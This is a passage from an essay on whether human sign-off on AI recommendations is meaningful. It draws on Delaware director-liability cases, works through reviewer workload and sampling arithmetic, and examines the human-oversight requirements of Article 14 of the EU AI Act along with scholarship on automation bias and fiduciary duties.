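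- **What question does the number answer?** What the whole company is worth, which is the question before the board.
- **Where did the inputs come from?** The company's own five-year forecast, which the directors saw in July.
- **How much does the answer depend on the discount rate?** A great deal. One point either way gives about $48 or $65. This tells the directors that $55 is uncertain, but not that it is too low.
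- **Why 10.5%?** The system replies that leasing companies own expensive equipment and suffer in recessions. That is true and sounds sensible, but it isn't why the rate is too high.
- **How accurate has the system been?** It was within 8% on average for 300 past sales. Hardly any of those companies had accounts like Trans Union's.
- **What does another system think?** It gives $56, because it learned from the same accounts and share prices.

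The directors approve the sale, and the shareholders lose $10 a share. I don't think anyone could fairly call these directors careless. Germany's plausibility check has the same weakness with human advisers, and Langenbucher sees a similar limit even in explainable AI.

A tester could have found this error before the meeting by inventing two companies with identical cash and different bookkeeping, then checking whether the system valued them differently. But the tester would have to suspect that bookkeeping mattered, which takes expertise the directors lack. A bid from another buyer would also help, because it would come from outside the model. So the approver's questions can reveal that a number measures the wrong thing, but specialists have to test whether a number that measures the right thing is accurate. The board's job is to find out whether that testing happened and on what kinds of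 company.

### How many minutes per approval?

In both examples, the directors had time to ask questions. The table uses assumed hours to show how quickly that time shrinks as the number of approvals grows.

| Workload | Time available | Time per approval |
|---|---|---|
| One large decision a month | 10 hours of reading and meetings | 10 hours |
| 20 approvals a day | 7 hours | 21 minutes |
| 300 approvals a day | 7 hours | 84 seconds |
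| 300 approvals a day, alongside another job | 1 hour | 12 seconds |

Finding out what question a recommendation answers, where the inputs came from and what is missing might take ten minutes. At that rate, reviewing 300 recommendations a day would take 50 hours. One person could review 42 of them (14%) in a seven-hour day and would be approving the other 258 without review.

A company could instead have the reviewer properly check 30 randomly chosen recommendations each day and let the rest through unchecked. Suppose six recommendations a day, or 2%, contain the same kind of mistake, and the reviewer always recognizes it. The chance of finding at least one is 47% on the first day and about 96% by the end of the fifth. By then the company will have acted on more than two dozen bad recommendations. That may be tolerable for $40 refunds. But if the danger is a single disastrous action, the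 sample has only a 10% chance of including it.

The reviewer in that arrangement supervises a system rather than approving each decision. This resembles a board's oversight duty more than its duty to be informed about a particular proposal. Such supervision is worthwhile, but the company shouldn't describe it as human approval of every recommendation. For actions that are too dangerous to review only a sample, the company has to reduce their number or pay for more reviewers.

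### Is the legal standard too weak for this?

Even if all of these comparisons hold, company law may be the wrong model for approving AI recommendations. Delaware courts use a lenient gross negligence test to decide when directors should be liable for a bad decision, and the test wasn't designed to prevent errors. A process that is good enough to win a lawsuit may be far too weak for an AI system whose actions can hurt people.

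If an AI system runs a town's waterworks and an engineer must approve its recommended change in the chemical dose, almost every argument for leniency towards directors fails. The residents have one water supply, so they can't spread their risk as shareholders do by investing in many companies. They also never chose to bear the risk in return for a profit. Too much caution can ruin a business, but refusing the change usually just leaves the current dose in place. Disney's compensation committee won its case with a process well short of best practice, and that standard is too low for an engineer in charge of drinking water.

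I think this objection defeats any attempt to use gross negligence as a safety standard. It is weaker against the separate conditions for informed approval that courts have identified. The engineer should know what question the recommendation answers, have the important facts before deciding, ask about obvious gaps, and be free to refuse. Trans Union's directors had lost that freedom by January 1981. These conditions don't depend on who would pay damages. If one of them is missing, the engineer's signature adds very little protection, whatever the stakes.

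They are therefore a usable minimum. A manager can check most of them without understanding the AI system, by asking the engineer what the last recommendation was for and when anyone last refused one. The waterworks also needs safeguards that still work when the engineer is tired. It could set a hard limit on how far the dose may change in a day, try each change on one tank first, and install a separate sensor that shuts off the supply. A company may meet the minimum, keep the signatures on file, and never add these safeguards.

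### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The human oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does aim at prevention. Its stated purpose is to prevent or minimise the risks that high-risk AI systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Stand-alone high-risk systems include some used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A board's use of AI to value a takeover target would not normally fall within those fields.

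Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the organization using it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

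- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

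None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products.

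Article 14 goes further than Delaware law in one way, because it requires the power to intervene before anything has gone wrong. But it mostly concerns what a reviewer is able to do, whereas a court judging directors looks at what they did. A reviewer with twelve seconds per decision could have a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still approve everything. The article requires oversight to suit the risks and the context of use, which could support a limit on workload, but it doesn't specify one.

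*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The arithmetic on case volume supports the point about context, since the employer usually decides how many cases each reviewer must clear. Experiments also give little reason to expect that awareness of the bias will be enough to prevent it.

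### Assisting judgment or replacing it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention boards, but Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, expect the Act to affect how courts think about directors, even outside Europe. In their account, courts defer to directors because the decisions, including the bad ones, are the directors' own. If a board adopts the output of a system it neither understands nor questions, there may be no human judgment to defer to. They consider deference justified only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for" the directors' judgment.

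Montagnani and Passador compare an AI system with an adviser who has a conflict of interest. In the 2011 *Del Monte* case, the Delaware Court of Chancery faulted directors for relying on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them properly. An AI vendor may also have commercial interests that differ from the company's, and Montagnani and Passador think future courts may expect directors to investigate those interests. Directors could show that they were really involved by recording their deliberations, setting a procedure for handling strange outputs, and noting when they disagreed with the system. But record-keeping can become what Montagnani and Passador, borrowing Michael Power's phrase, call "rituals of verification", meaning audits and checklists that satisfy a regulator while nobody examines the system.

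It is less clear how much new law Passador and Montagnani want. In a blog post, *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the AI Act*, they announce two "novel fiduciary duties", AI due care and AI loyalty oversight. In the full paper, they say that they propose no new duties and treat both as ways of reading the existing ones. The paper's version is easier to defend, since directors already have to question a report and ask who profits from it.

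Their account of why courts defer also omits the risk of hindsight bias, judges' lack of business training and the value of risk-taking. These reasons still apply when software prepared the recommendation, so a court could have good grounds to defer to a board that relied heavily on AI, provided that the board actually made a decision.

A board that drills a well on a geologist's advice can't explain the geophysics, but it can explain why it trusted the survey, what the well would cost if the survey was wrong, and what result would have made it decide not to drill. The blog post therefore goes too far when it says that deference loses its foundation if directors can't explain how a decision was reached. Directors who accept an AI recommendation unchanged may be able to explain the same kinds of things, in which case the system has assisted them. If they can't name anything that would have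 led them to refuse, the system has probably made the decision in their place.
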